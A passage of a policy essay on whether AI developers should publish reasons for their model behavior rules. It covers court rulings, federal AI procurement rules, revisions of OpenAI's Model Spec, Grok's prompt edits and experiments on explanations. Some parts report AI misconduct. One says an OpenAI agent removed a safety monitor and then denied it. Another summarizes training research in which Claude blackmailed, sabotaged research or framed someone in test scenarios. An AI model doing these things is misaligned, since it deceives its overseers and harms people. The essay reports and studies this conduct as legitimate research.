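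AB 587 did not literally require companies to give reasons. A law that did, and that listed abortion and immigration as topics to cover, would probably fare even worse in court. But courts don't treat every compelled reason this strictly. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have applied the most lenient test to a federal rule requiring companies to explain why they buy back their own shares. AB 2013 also requires some explanation, since developers must state the purpose of any cleaning or processing of their data. In the decision excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026), Judge Bernal was inclined to see that law's disclosures as factual and uncontroversial, though he applied intermediate scrutiny.

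These rulings suggest how the Ninth Circuit might treat some hypothetical duties for AI developers.

| Hypothetical duty | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Publish the behavior rules you already have | Probably allowed, though the court left open a similar question about terms of service |
| Explain why your model keeps its answers short | Probably commercial speech, so a less demanding test |
| Explain all your rules, whatever their subject | Unclear, because this includes the political ones |
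| Explain your rules on abortion, immigration and gun control | Strict scrutiny, and probably unconstitutional |

The law is still changing. Bernal thought xAI had a "distinct possibility of prevailing" on its free speech claim once both sides had presented more evidence. At the November hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. Legal experts worry that the appeal could undermine other AI transparency laws, according to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*. In another free speech case that month, the Ninth Circuit let California require companies to report the greenhouse gases from their own operations and purchased energy, but temporarily blocked it from requiring reports on indirect emissions and climate-related financial risk, as Law360 reported in *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate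 Disclosure Requirements*. This roughly fits Sokhansanj and Arnold's advice that legislators should ask for facts rather than judgments, which would usually exclude the reasons for a political rule.

*X Corp.* is less encouraging for companies that hope to avoid controversy by staying silent. Smith observed in a footnote that a platform will face a backlash however it moderates these topics, and even if it declines to define them. The public reaction to Grok's political rules suggests that the same applies to chatbots.

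### Federal contracts and "woke AI"

The federal government has meanwhile used its purchasing power to get more disclosure. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which says that the language models agencies buy should be truthful and politically neutral. Developers must not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgments unless these are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A developer that publishes a political rule can argue that it has satisfied the order because users can see the judgment.

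In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, Vought (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies must ask every vendor for its usage policy, a summary of the model's training and risks, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. They can also ask for system prompts, bias test results and any changes made to comply with US state or foreign regulations. Where practicable, they should avoid demanding sensitive technical data. An agency should be able to cancel the contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation.

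None of these requests covers the reasons behind a developer's rules, so a company could satisfy them with the rules alone. Giving reasons might only give officials more to object to. Suppose a company writes, "The model avoids jokes about ethnic groups, because such jokes reinforce historical discrimination." Many officials would accept the rule but might call the reason ideological. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles purchasing for much of the government, drafted a contract clause that treated diversity, equity and inclusion as an "ideological dogma". According to Fox Rothschild's *What GSA's New Draft AI Procurement Clause Could Mean* (2026), the government could suspend a system that violated the principles, and a contractor that lost its contract might have to pay for the system's removal.

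A neutral reason, such as "people of every political view should be able to use this product," would instead help a company show that it meant to comply. The procurement rules therefore discourage companies from giving some reasons but encourage them to give others.

The government has gone on to tighten these rules:

- In May 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) made procurement policies based on Vought's guidance mandatory throughout the department.
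- GSA's March draft had required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply with the principles. Its June draft dropped that qualification, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, so contractors simply had to ensure compliance. But GSA also added protections for trade secrets, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* notes.
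- Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the June draft, including the principles, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*.
- GSA issued the clause around the start of October, ahead of formal rulemaking and with some changes in response to comments, as Will reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026). Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, gave its effective date as October 19.

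Vought's guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

One official has used a published model spec against its developer. In March 2026 the Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries. Semafor reported that Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, complained on a podcast that Claude might have a "policy bias based on their constitution". He cited the constitution again on CNBC, where he said Claude models "pollute" the supply chain (The Decoder, *US War Department CTO says Anthropic's AI models "pollute" the supply chain*). A company that saw this could reasonably worry about publishing its values.

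But the constitution probably didn't cause the dispute. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a California Law Review article, attributes it to two limits in Anthropic's contract, which ruled out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Anthropic had acknowledged that its constitution doesn't govern military uses. Michael could have made much the same complaint about a list of rules without reasons, since he objected to the values themselves.

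OpenAI and Anthropic both explained some of their political rules after the July 2025 order, which suggests that the order did not make them afraid to explain such rules altogether. OpenAI explained its rule against targeted political messages in the Model Spec of October 2025. Anthropic gave reasons in two of the nine political paragraphs of its November 2026 prompt, including the one about not influencing people. These reasons are mild and nonpartisan, so both companies might still have withheld more contentious ones.

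### The right to stay silent and the motive for it

*X Corp.* would probably protect OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI equally if California ordered them to explain their political rules. But the three companies differ greatly in how much they explain themselves, and a right they share can't account for that. The ruling also can't explain why OpenAI gave no reason for replacing its self-harm rule in May 2024, four months before the court ruled.

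A company's arguments in court are also weak evidence of its motives, because lawyers usually raise every argument that might win. xAI argued that AB 2013 compelled it to speak, took its property and was too vague to follow. It might have cared about all three, or mainly about the cost of complying.

A company can also resist an order to disclose something it would willingly publish. X, which Elon Musk owns, went to court to avoid telling California how it defined hate speech and misinformation. Three months after X won its settlement, Musk's xAI voluntarily published Grok's instructions, including one to be skeptical of mainstream media.

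## What happened when published rules changed

Developers may keep their reasons private because a stated reason could make a rule harder to change or give political opponents something to attack. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have all changed their published rules, so we can check whether either problem followed.

### Seven editions of the Model Spec

OpenAI calls its Model Spec a "living document" and dates each edition.

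| Edition | Days since the previous one | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| May 8, 2024 | | First edition |
| February 12, 2025 | 280 | New system for ranking instructions; new rules on controversial topics |
| September 12, 2025 | 212 | Rules for agents, meaning models that take actions for a user |
| October 27, 2025 | 45 | Guidance on delusions, mania and emotional reliance on the model |
| December 18, 2025 | 52 | Principles for users under 18 |
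| August 18, 2026 | 243 | Guidance on false premises; advice for older models removed |
| October 29, 2026 | 72 | Rules reorganized around five values; most style rules removed |

That makes six revisions in 904 days, an average of one every 151 days. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it would stop writing a blog post for every update, so the list may be missing a minor revision. A seventh revision would shorten the average to 129 days.

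OpenAI revised its Model Spec more often after the February 2025 edition, which explained more than the first. If giving reasons made rules harder to change, revisions should have slowed. According to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary by the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, OpenAI co-founder John Schulman observed that the new edition derived several previously arbitrary rules from broader principles. That edition came 280 days after the original, and the five revisions since then have taken 125 days each on average.

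This is weak evidence against the claim, because OpenAI also had more to revise. It launched agents, and people sued it over ChatGPT's conversations with teenagers. Most of the revisions also added rules, and on Schauer's account a published reason causes trouble for a company only when the company acts against it. Principles for teenagers, for example, don't contradict anything OpenAI had said about adults. Cases where OpenAI removed or weakened a rule are a better test.

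### The rule against changing minds

OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* records that the first edition told models, "Don't try to change anyone's mind," on the grounds that a model should inform people without trying to influence them. OpenAI took this quite far: in an example quoted in *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, a user insists that the Earth is flat, and the model may answer, "Everyone's entitled to their own beliefs, and I'm not here to persuade you!" *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion of that edition, suggested that the model should persuade as little as possible but say openly when it was doing so.

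OpenAI dropped the rule in February 2025. It kept a narrower version of the reason, since models still had to avoid "steering users with an agenda". It now also wanted models to give critical feedback when appropriate, which it said users had requested. OpenAI added a new argument that refusing to discuss a topic can itself be a kind of agenda, which McKay quotes in *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update*. By October 2026, according to Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), the model could take a side when a user asked it to.

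So OpenAI kept part of the old reason and judged that other considerations outweighed the rest, without saying what had been wrong with the rule. OpenAI argues that published rules constrain it by forcing changes to be explicit, but its February 2025 announcement doesn't mention this change, and readers had to compare the two editions to notice it. Even Mowshowitz, who compared them closely, left the deletion out of his list of key changes. There is little evidence that publishing the old reason made it harder for OpenAI to reverse the rule.

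### The reaction to the rules on controversial topics

The February 2025 edition is also a good test of whether publishing reasons exposes a developer to political criticism. OpenAI wrote at length about intellectual freedom, arguing that progress depends on a free exchange of views, and told its models to give thoughtful answers to politically and culturally sensitive questions. The Verge reported that the document grew from about 10 pages to 63 and that OpenAI's staff expected some of it to be contentious.

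Mowshowitz called the emphasis on intellectual freedom "pretty great". TechCrunch suggested that OpenAI might be trying to please the new Trump administration, which the company denied. This political criticism targeted a motive that OpenAI hadn't stated. Critics could have made the same suggestion about a rule published without reasons three weeks after the inauguration, and OpenAI would have had less to say in reply.

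OpenAI also replaced a flattering reason with a blunter one. In the first edition it wanted its models to "reflect well on OpenAI" by respecting social norms and the law, while in the second it wanted to protect its "license to operate" from legal and reputational harm. The second wording admits that some rules exist to protect the company, and a company afraid of its critics would be unlikely to choose it. Mowshowitz preferred the older ideal but agreed with Schulman that the new wording was refreshingly honest.

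Readers also proposed reasons for an omission that turned out to be accidental. In the new edition, OpenAI listed ways a model might come to pursue the wrong goal, such as misunderstanding the user or being misled by a third party. Mowshowitz asked why the list assumed that the fault never lay with the model itself, and several people offered explanations. Then Jason Wolfe, who works on the Model Spec at OpenAI, replied that someone had accidentally deleted the word "misalignment" while copy editing, and that OpenAI would restore it. An omission is therefore not always evidence of a company's motives.

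### Side effects and style

In September 2025 OpenAI added a rule that agents should control and communicate the side effects of their actions, for instance by avoiding irreversible steps where possible and telling the user about any they take. OpenAI gave the rule its highest rank, "root", so no user could override it. In October 2026 it lowered the rule to "user" level, which lets users override it with an explicit instruction.

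OpenAI still wanted agents to be careful with side effects, which was the reason for the old rule. It added a root-level rule telling the model to treat side effects as real when a task looks like a simulation or a test, unless it has explicit instructions otherwise. The changelog entry quoted in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) records the demotion without explaining it. The timing was awkward because, as Constantin points out, OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied it. Mowshowitz reported that, according to Anthropic's model Claude Opus, the demotion made no practical difference, but he wrote that it still made him sad.

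Mowshowitz objected more strongly to another change. OpenAI had removed two sections called "Love humanity" and "Be curious", and described this as retiring style guidance. He answered that loving humanity isn't a style. OpenAI's description gave him something specific to criticize, much as we would expect from the commitment argument. Still, one pointed objection in a newsletter is a minor harm, and Constantin reports that OpenAI was asking the public where people disagreed with the new balance.

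OpenAI did explain the October rewrite as a whole. Its release notes, which Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* reproduces, refer readers to a blog post, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, for the rationale. In the post, OpenAI argues that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. A reason based on what models can currently do works much like one marked "for now", since the company can drop the rule when the models improve.

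OpenAI gave no clear reason for revising its self-harm rule. That revision is now evidence in court and has probably harmed the company more than any other change to its rules.

### Anthropic's rule about feelings

Anthropic also reversed its position on how Claude should talk about feelings. In one of its 2023 principles, Anthropic told Claude to prefer answers that did not imply it had feelings, preferences or a life history. Anthropic had adapted this principle from the rules for Sparrow, an earlier DeepMind chatbot. In the 2026 constitution, Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Claude has experiences that matter morally. If Claude has something like emotions, Anthropic wants it to be able to express them in suitable settings rather than hide them.

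Anthropic explained the new position in some detail. It could train Claude to confidently deny having any moral status, but it doesn't think the evidence justifies that confidence, and it doesn't want Claude to assert things the evidence doesn't support. The only reason it gave for discarding the old principle was its general argument against standalone rules.

The new passage attracted plenty of attention. Some journalists took it as a hint that Claude might be conscious, and skeptics wondered whether Anthropic believed this or found it useful. Critics seem to have objected much more to the new claim than to any inconsistency with 2023. This suggests that a company can draw criticism the first time it publishes an interesting reason, even if it never changes its mind.

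The case is less useful for judging how hard it is to reverse a stated reason, because Anthropic had published the 2023 principle without a reason of its own and so had little to retract. The reversal would have been more awkward if Anthropic had written in 2023, "because Claude has no feelings". It would have been easy if the stated reason had been "because users may be misled about a question that nobody can yet answer", since that concern remains in the new text.

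### Unexplained edits to Grok

xAI offers the nearest thing to a comparison, because it changed its rules and said almost nothing about why. In early July 2025 it added a line to the published prompt for Grok's account on X, telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. Grok then posted antisemitic comments, and xAI deleted the line within days. Neither edit came with a reason in the prompt.

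xAI drew criticism even though it withheld its reasons. Critics could point to a motive because Elon Musk had complained in June that Grok was repeating the legacy media. xAI later blamed the posts on different text, the line that Willison found missing from its published prompts. Chan attributes the posts to an unauthorized change to the system prompt, and adds that xAI's risk framework of August 2025 described no measures to prevent such changes. The public record doesn't show who wrote the missing text or what they hoped it would do.

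That same month, a user of Grok 4 Heavy, a $300-a-month version, asked to see its system prompt. Grok refused, and when asked whether it had explicit instructions to keep the prompt hidden, it answered yes. Willison first reported this as xAI going back on its policy of openness, then added two corrections. The prompt might have failed to display because of a bug in the interface, or Grok might have been searching the web and finding the prompt of the ordinary Grok 4. He concluded that outsiders couldn't tell which explanation was right. xAI could have settled the matter with a one-sentence statement, but without one, readers had only the chatbot's description of itself.

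But publishing a reason for the rule would not have prevented the larger scandal, because people were angry about what Grok posted. A reason might have helped readers understand what xAI was trying to do. For example, if xAI had written "because Grok has been refusing to report well-supported crime statistics," readers would have known that the company wanted accuracy and could have judged whether the rule was a sensible way to get it. If the true reason was that Musk disliked Grok's politics, publishing it would have made things worse.

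### Promises cost more than reasons

The clearest example of a damaging retreat involves a different kind of document, the safety frameworks in which AI companies describe the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model turns out to be dangerous. In 2023 Anthropic promised in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to pause developing more powerful models if its safety measures weren't ready for them. Chan thinks this policy's publication probably led other developers to write similar ones.

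In February 2026 Anthropic gave up the unconditional promise. It explained that if one company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the world might be less safe. The argument is serious, and some people who want AI development to slow down accept it. Outside reviewers of the companies' safety practices still criticized the decision.

Anthropic withdrew a promise, so this case doesn't show that companies should explain as little as possible. People may rely on a promise about what a company will do, whereas a reason explains why the company made a choice and can remain true after something else outweighs it. If Anthropic had written only, "We test our models for dangerous abilities because those abilities may grow faster than our safeguards," it could have repeated that sentence in 2026 and added its worry about competitors. Critics might have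 disliked the new policy, but they couldn't have accused Anthropic of breaking its word.

The Model Spec contains both promises and reasons. In a section added in September 2025, OpenAI promises to optimize its models' responses for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. An internal target for minutes spent in ChatGPT could show that OpenAI had broken that promise. The Spec's argument that avoiding a topic can be an agenda, by contrast, is a reason. When OpenAI rewrote the Spec in October 2026, it moved rules between ranks and removed whole sections, but Mowshowitz found the red-line principles, its most basic commitments, unchanged. Companies may find promises harder to revise, but OpenAI may have kept these because it still agreed with them.

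A company that wants to stay flexible therefore has good reason to make few promises, but much less reason to withhold its explanations, unless it expects readers to mistake them for promises. Some readers will make that mistake. If a company says "We let adults discuss any topic because we trust them" and later restricts a topic, people who want to discuss that topic will take the sentence as a promise.

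### Pressure to show compliance

Companies also face pressure to prove that their models follow the published rules, and Chan fears this pressure could make the rules vaguer or less complete. He adds that a developer might still work privately on the behaviors it left out and describe them publicly once it succeeds.

OpenAI's record is mixed. The company began publishing results on compliance in the same month that the Spec grew to 63 pages, and it still admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the rules. Neither fact suggests that the rules are getting vaguer. But Mowshowitz complains that many of the examples in the October 2026 edition have obvious answers and don't show what the model should do in hard cases, although OpenAI had written in March that good examples should bring out difficult conflicts. Growing pressure to show compliance probably doesn't explain the easy examples,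 even though they are easier to pass, because Mowshowitz made much the same complaint about the February 2025 edition.

Chan's warning applies more to rules than to reasons. An evaluator can check whether a model refused to reveal someone's address, but can't grade it against a reason such as "because people have a right to privacy". If developers do make their rules vaguer, readers will need the reasons more, because knowing the purpose of a vague rule helps them work out what the model should do.

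### What revision histories can't settle

There are few cases, and the companies differ in ways that matter more than how much they explain their rules. xAI has an unusually political owner and an account that posts publicly, so everyone can see its mistakes. OpenAI has far more users than Anthropic. According to Constantin, Microsoft published a rulebook in September 2026, which is too recent to have a useful history of changes.

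These cases also lack a control group. Nobody knows how people would have received OpenAI's February 2025 rules without the paragraphs on intellectual freedom, or Grok's July prompt with an explanation. Companies also choose which rules to explain. If they explain the ones they feel sure about, explained rules will last longer even if the explanations have no effect. And if fear of criticism leads a company to keep a bad rule, its revision history will contain no sign of this.

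A researcher could improve on this by comparing rules within one document. OpenAI keeps an archive of Model Spec editions starting with February 2025, so the researcher could mark each rule as explained or unexplained and count how many of each kind OpenAI later reversed. The sample would be small, though. If OpenAI reversed 20% of its unexplained rules and 10% of its explained ones, the researcher would need about 200 rules of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, but *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists fewer than 50 rules in all.

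## Experiments on the effects of giving reasons

Experiments have a control group, which revision histories lack, because the researcher decides who sees a reason. They can show whether a company would be right to fear giving reasons, or wrong to think that reasons achieve nothing, but they can't reveal why a particular developer withheld its reasons.

### Jurors and companies that weighed safety against cost

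In 1999 a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors (GM) to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over a car fire that burned six people. The plaintiffs' lawyers relied on a 1973 GM memo that valued a human life at $200,000 and concluded that preventing fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. In *Corporate Risk Analysis* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi asked whether juries punish companies for doing this kind of analysis even when they do it well.

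Viscusi gave 489 adults who were eligible for jury service a short account of a fatal defect in a car's electrical system. The company could have prevented ten expected deaths by spending $40 million, or $4 million per life, but had chosen not to. It had already been ordered to pay $800,000 in compensation. Different groups read different accounts of how the company had made its choice. Everyone then said whether it should also pay punitive damages, and how much. He followed this with a second study of 206 people (Viscusi 2002), and brings the results together in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015).

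| What the company did | Favored punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis; it thought the risk was insignificant | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million | No lower | $10 million |
| Analysis by a staff engineer, which the company never used | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, plus an account of how similar studies had made its cars safer | 76% | $1 million |

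The $10 million award is the surprising one, because federal car-safety regulators also used the $3 million figure at the time. By their method, ten lives were worth $30 million, less than the $40 million cost, so the company had followed the government's approach. Viscusi suspects that jurors tried to exceed the $3 million figure because they wanted to give the company a stronger incentive than it had given itself.

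These results support caution about publishing reasons that weigh lives against money. If a developer wrote that a stricter suicide filter would prevent a few deaths but drive away too many users, a jury might well react as Viscusi's participants did. But saying nothing would not have protected the carmaker much, since 85% of participants wanted to punish it even when it had done no analysis.

The last row of the table is more encouraging for a company with a respectable reason. In that version, the company explained that it had chosen other design changes that might save more lives for less money. The gap between this group and the one that read about the unused analysis was 89% to 76%. If the explanation made no difference, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in 80 tries. The comparison with the company that did no analysis is weaker, because those participants came from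 the earlier study. If each group had about 100 people, chance would produce the gap in that comparison about one time in ten.

An explanation of why ChatGPT should keep talking to a suicidal user, the point at issue in the Raine case, could resemble that last version. For example, the sentence "A flat refusal may leave a person in danger with nobody to talk to" compares one danger to the user with another and doesn't mention money. Judging by Viscusi's evidence, such a sentence would probably do OpenAI little harm with a jury and might help it slightly.

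### Objections to the mock-jury evidence

Viscusi thinks hindsight biases jurors because they compare a small cost per car with a death they know has happened. MacCoun, in *The Costs and Benefits of Letting Juries Punish Corporations*, accepts the results for the sake of argument but doubts this explanation. Every participant knew about the deaths, so hindsight alone can't explain why the groups differed. He suggests that jurors may have different values from economists and may blame a company more for knowingly accepting a death. If he is right, a better cost-benefit analysis won't help a company, but giving a reason that doesn't put a price on lives might.

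MacCoun also warns that simulations can show that a bias exists but can't measure its size in real trials. Vidmar's *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* (2004) goes further and attacks a book in which Viscusi, Cass Sunstein and three colleagues collected their experiments on punitive damages. Exxon paid for much of the research and cited it in its own litigation. In one of the book's other experiments, the whole "trial" was thirteen sentences long, and only two gave the defendant's side. Vidmar also points out that real punitive awards are uncommon. Florida's state courts averaged about 23 a year from 1989 to 1998, and just over 7% of them, or fewer than two a year, involved defective products.

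Viscusi's participants also decided alone, while real jurors deliberate. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* (2003) describes another experiment from the book, in which 27% of more than 500 mock juries awarded at least as much as their most generous member had wanted before deliberating. Viscusi's figures could therefore be too low, though they could also be too high, since a real defendant can call witnesses and judges can reduce an award. Feigenson calls the finding about cost-benefit analysis striking, but he thinks the book often slants its presentation against juries. The direction of Viscusi's result is therefore more trustworthy than his dollar amounts.

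Viscusi varied whether the company had analyzed the risk, and his jurors learned of the analysis even though the company hadn't published it. An AI developer that fears this kind of evidence would therefore have to avoid both publishing its reasons and writing them down.

In 2014 GM recalled millions of cars, many of them for faulty ignition switches, a defect that had caused at least 13 deaths. The 315-page report that GM commissioned on the failure mentions no safety studies of the switch, and GM had told staff to avoid words such as "defect". Viscusi attributes this to the verdicts of earlier decades. The evidence is circumstantial, since a careless company might also have done no studies. But if he is right, fear of liability can lead companies not to produce studies or written reasons at all, as well as to withhold those they have. An AI company might have no written reason for a rule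 because its lawyers discouraged anyone from writing one.

### When reasons make decisions more acceptable

A company may care more about whether ordinary readers accept a behavior rule as fair than about how jurors react to it. Political scientists have studied a similar question about public decisions. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy* (2014), De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues gave participants short descriptions of how representatives had made decisions in schools. The descriptions differed in how open the decision-makers had been, and the researchers measured how willing participants were to accept the procedure.

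In the working version of their paper, De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011) compared two kinds of openness. Under openness about process, which they call "fishbowl transparency", people can watch the decision being made. Under openness about rationale, officials decide behind closed doors and explain themselves afterwards. The researchers found that a careful explanation could make people significantly more willing to accept the procedure. Full openness did better only if the discussion people saw came close to a democratic ideal, with respectful and rational argument.

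OpenAI has done roughly the opposite with its rule on creators' rights. It describes the process behind its Model Spec but gives no reason for the rule. If the school results apply here, a short explanation would make people more willing to accept the rule than describing the process does, because outsiders can't see the discussions to judge their quality.

However, people can accept a procedure without agreeing with its result. A user who wants ChatGPT to take her side on abortion may still dislike a rule against it after reading the reason, and may only become more willing to believe that OpenAI made the rule fairly. That would still be useful to a company that wants to keep customers on both sides of a dispute, so these experiments weaken the case for withholding reasons to avoid controversy.

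Giving reasons works less well for some subjects. In an experiment with more than 1,000 participants, the effect of openness depended on the policy area (Business of Government, 2014). In *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects*, de Fine Licht (2014) argues that openness is less effective for decisions that trade off human life or well-being against other goals. People often object to the tradeoff itself, and an open explanation makes it harder to overlook. The schools in her colleagues' earlier research rarely have to make such decisions, but AI developers do when they write rules about suicide, drugs or medical advice.

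### Reasons that explain nothing

Even a reason that explains nothing can persuade people to accept a request. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978), researchers asked people at a university copying machine to let them go first. Some gave no reason, some said they were in a rush, and some said "because I have to make copies", which was true of everyone in line. A request counted as small if the researcher had fewer pages to copy than the other person. Silicon Canals gives the results for the 120 participants.

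| Reason given | Agreed to a small request | Agreed to a large request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "Because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| In a rush | 94% | 42% |

The empty reason worked about as well as the real one for small requests, but only the real reason helped with large ones. The six groups averaged only 20 people each, so the difference between 60% and 93% amounts to a few people.

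Later researchers have questioned what the result means. Benassi et al. (1993), in *The Mindfulness of Ostensibly Thoughtless Action*, found the same pattern of agreement but disputed Langer's view that people were acting without thinking. Folkes, in *Mindlessness or Mindfulness* (1984), found that agreement varied with the kind of reason, which suggests that people pay some attention to content. The experiment is still popular. *Mindlessness in the Interpretation of a Study on Mindlessness* (2024) counts 1,514 citations of the original paper and gives examples of articles that mention it uncritically.

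Whether or not Langer's subjects were thinking, they accepted a reason that contained no information, so acceptance doesn't show that a reason is good. OpenAI could probably make its profanity rule more acceptable to a few users by adding "because some language is not appropriate", but this wouldn't tell anyone when the model may swear. A company that measured only users' reactions might conclude that such phrases were enough.

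The result also makes it less plausible that developers deliberately withhold their reasons for minor rules. Most users have little at stake in a rule about profanity or bullet points, so almost any reason would satisfy them. Staff who omit the reason give up an easy benefit, more likely because they never thought about it than because they feared the consequences.

### Users who meet a refusal

Users encounter many of a chatbot's behavior rules when it declines to answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining a refusal makes it less annoying. Each of the 599 participants, all U.S. adults, saw an AI's responses to 18 questions. Some answers were correct and others were false but convincing. The AI also refused to answer zero, two or four of the questions, depending on the participant's group.

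In half of the groups that saw refusals, the AI said only that it was unable to answer. In the others, it added either that it couldn't find enough relevant information or that it had found conflicting information. Participants rated their satisfaction with each response from 1 to 5.

When participants saw two refusals, explanations raised average satisfaction with a refusal from 1.23 to 1.91. When they saw four, explanations raised it only from 1.24 to 1.41, a difference that could be due to chance. Repetition may have weakened the effect, since participants who saw four explained refusals read each of the two explanations twice and may have begun to find the wording automatic. The experiment can't separate this from annoyance at the number of refusals.

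The benefit was limited, since even 1.91 is a poor score. Participants who saw two explained refusals were also slightly less satisfied overall than those who saw none (3.21 against 3.38). Similarly, Nahar and colleagues cite an earlier study by Zheng and others in which users preferred explained refusals to blunt ones but preferred to get what they had asked for.

Participants found false answers more satisfying than refusals, even though they recognized that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones. A developer that judged its rules by user satisfaction might train its model to make things up. As in the copying machine experiment, people's reactions are a poor guide to whether a rule or a reason is sound.

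These explanations concerned what the AI knew, such as "I found conflicting information," rather than company policy. Users might react differently to a policy reason such as "I can't print these lyrics because songwriters should be paid," which, unlike the explanations in the experiments, gives people a political position to attack and creates a commitment about other rules. The researchers also avoided polarizing topics such as politics and religion, and participants had no personal need for the answers.

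Still, the study weakens one possible excuse for leaving reasons out, which is that few people would read them in a model spec. A company can put a reason in the refusal itself, where the affected user will see it. The explanations in this experiment were only five to seven words long.

People may also care about where rules come from. In *Beyond Preferences* (2026), survey participants overwhelmingly preferred a constitution built from people's stated reasons and values to one produced by an earlier method. This is a good argument for asking people for their reasons when drafting rules, but it doesn't show that people would like the same rules better with the reasons published alongside them.

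### Models that learn from reasons

A company might write reasons for its model even if it expected no human to read them. Anthropic says that models apply rules better when they understand them, and its researchers have published evidence for a related claim. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations that gave it an incentive to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. It did so about 22% of the time before extra training.

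The researchers first trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. This reduced the rate only to 15%, although the examples closely resembled the test. They then produced new sets of examples in which the AI still resisted but more often discussed its ethics and values. Training on the best set reduced the rate to about 3%. The results were similar when every set contained 8,000 examples, so the improvement didn't come from using more data.

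The researchers also had Claude write conversations in which a user, rather than the AI, faced an ethical dilemma and asked for advice. Training on these conversations worked about as well as the best earlier training and used roughly one twenty-eighth as much text. In the last step of preparing the conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution. When the researchers skipped that step, the rate of misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%.

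In another test, researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about well-behaved AIs. The stories' narration could describe a character's reasons as well as its actions. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

The experiments don't directly compare rules alone with rules plus reasons. The first compares examples of good behavior that include more explanation with examples that include less, and the examples may have differed in other ways. To get the better examples, the researchers temporarily instructed Claude to be transparent, follow established norms and leave final decisions to humans. Some of the improvement may have come from that extra caution rather than from the reasoning. The researchers say they don't fully understand why several of their methods work, and that other companies might get different results.

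Adding reasons to training also doesn't always help. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) compared several ways of adding explanations to training on language tasks. One method consistently beat training on the correct answers alone, but two widely used methods consistently did worse. A company would therefore need to test whether its explanations helped, and it might keep a successful method secret even if the explanations were harmless to publish.

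### What this implies about missing reasons

If reasons improve a model's behavior, a developer has a practical motive to write them down. That makes it less likely that a published rule lacks a reason because nobody ever wrote one, and more likely that the company is withholding it. Suppose a developer has written reasons for a share *w* of its rules, deliberately keeps a share *s* of those reasons private, and publishes the rest. Among the rules it publishes without a reason, the share with a withheld reason is

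$$\frac{ws}{ws + (1-w)}$$

In a hypothetical example, a company keeps one in five of its written reasons private. If it has written reasons for 30% of its rules, about 8% of its unexplained rules have a withheld reason. If it has written reasons for 90%, the figure is 64%. The company withholds the same share of its reasons in both cases, but readers have much more cause to suspect a withheld reason behind an unexplained rule in the second.

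The formula overstates the change if omission is common, meaning that staff often write a reason for internal use and don't bother to copy it into the public document. It also assumes that the reasons in the training material are the company's own. In Anthropic's experiments, Claude wrote the training conversations with guidance from the constitution. A model asked why it won't print a song's lyrics could easily give several plausible reasons, none of which had led anyone at the company to adopt the rule. A developer could therefore have thousands of pages of explanation in its training data without having settled on a reason itself.

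The inference is strongest for a company that trains its models on explanations written by its staff, and weaker for one that trains mostly on examples of better and worse answers, because that company needs fewer written reasons. In either case, *Teaching Claude Why* is some evidence that trade secrecy is not a general explanation for why developers withhold their reasons, because Anthropic published the method, the results and the wording of its temporary instructions.

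### How far the results apply to AI companies

Viscusi's and de Fine Licht's results both suggest that a company should be careful when it explains decisions that put lives at risk. Those decisions include the rules most likely to lead to lawsuits against a developer. A cautious company could therefore explain most of its rules and take special care with a few, such as those on suicide. Neither result gives it much reason to leave its rules on song lyrics or profanity unexplained.

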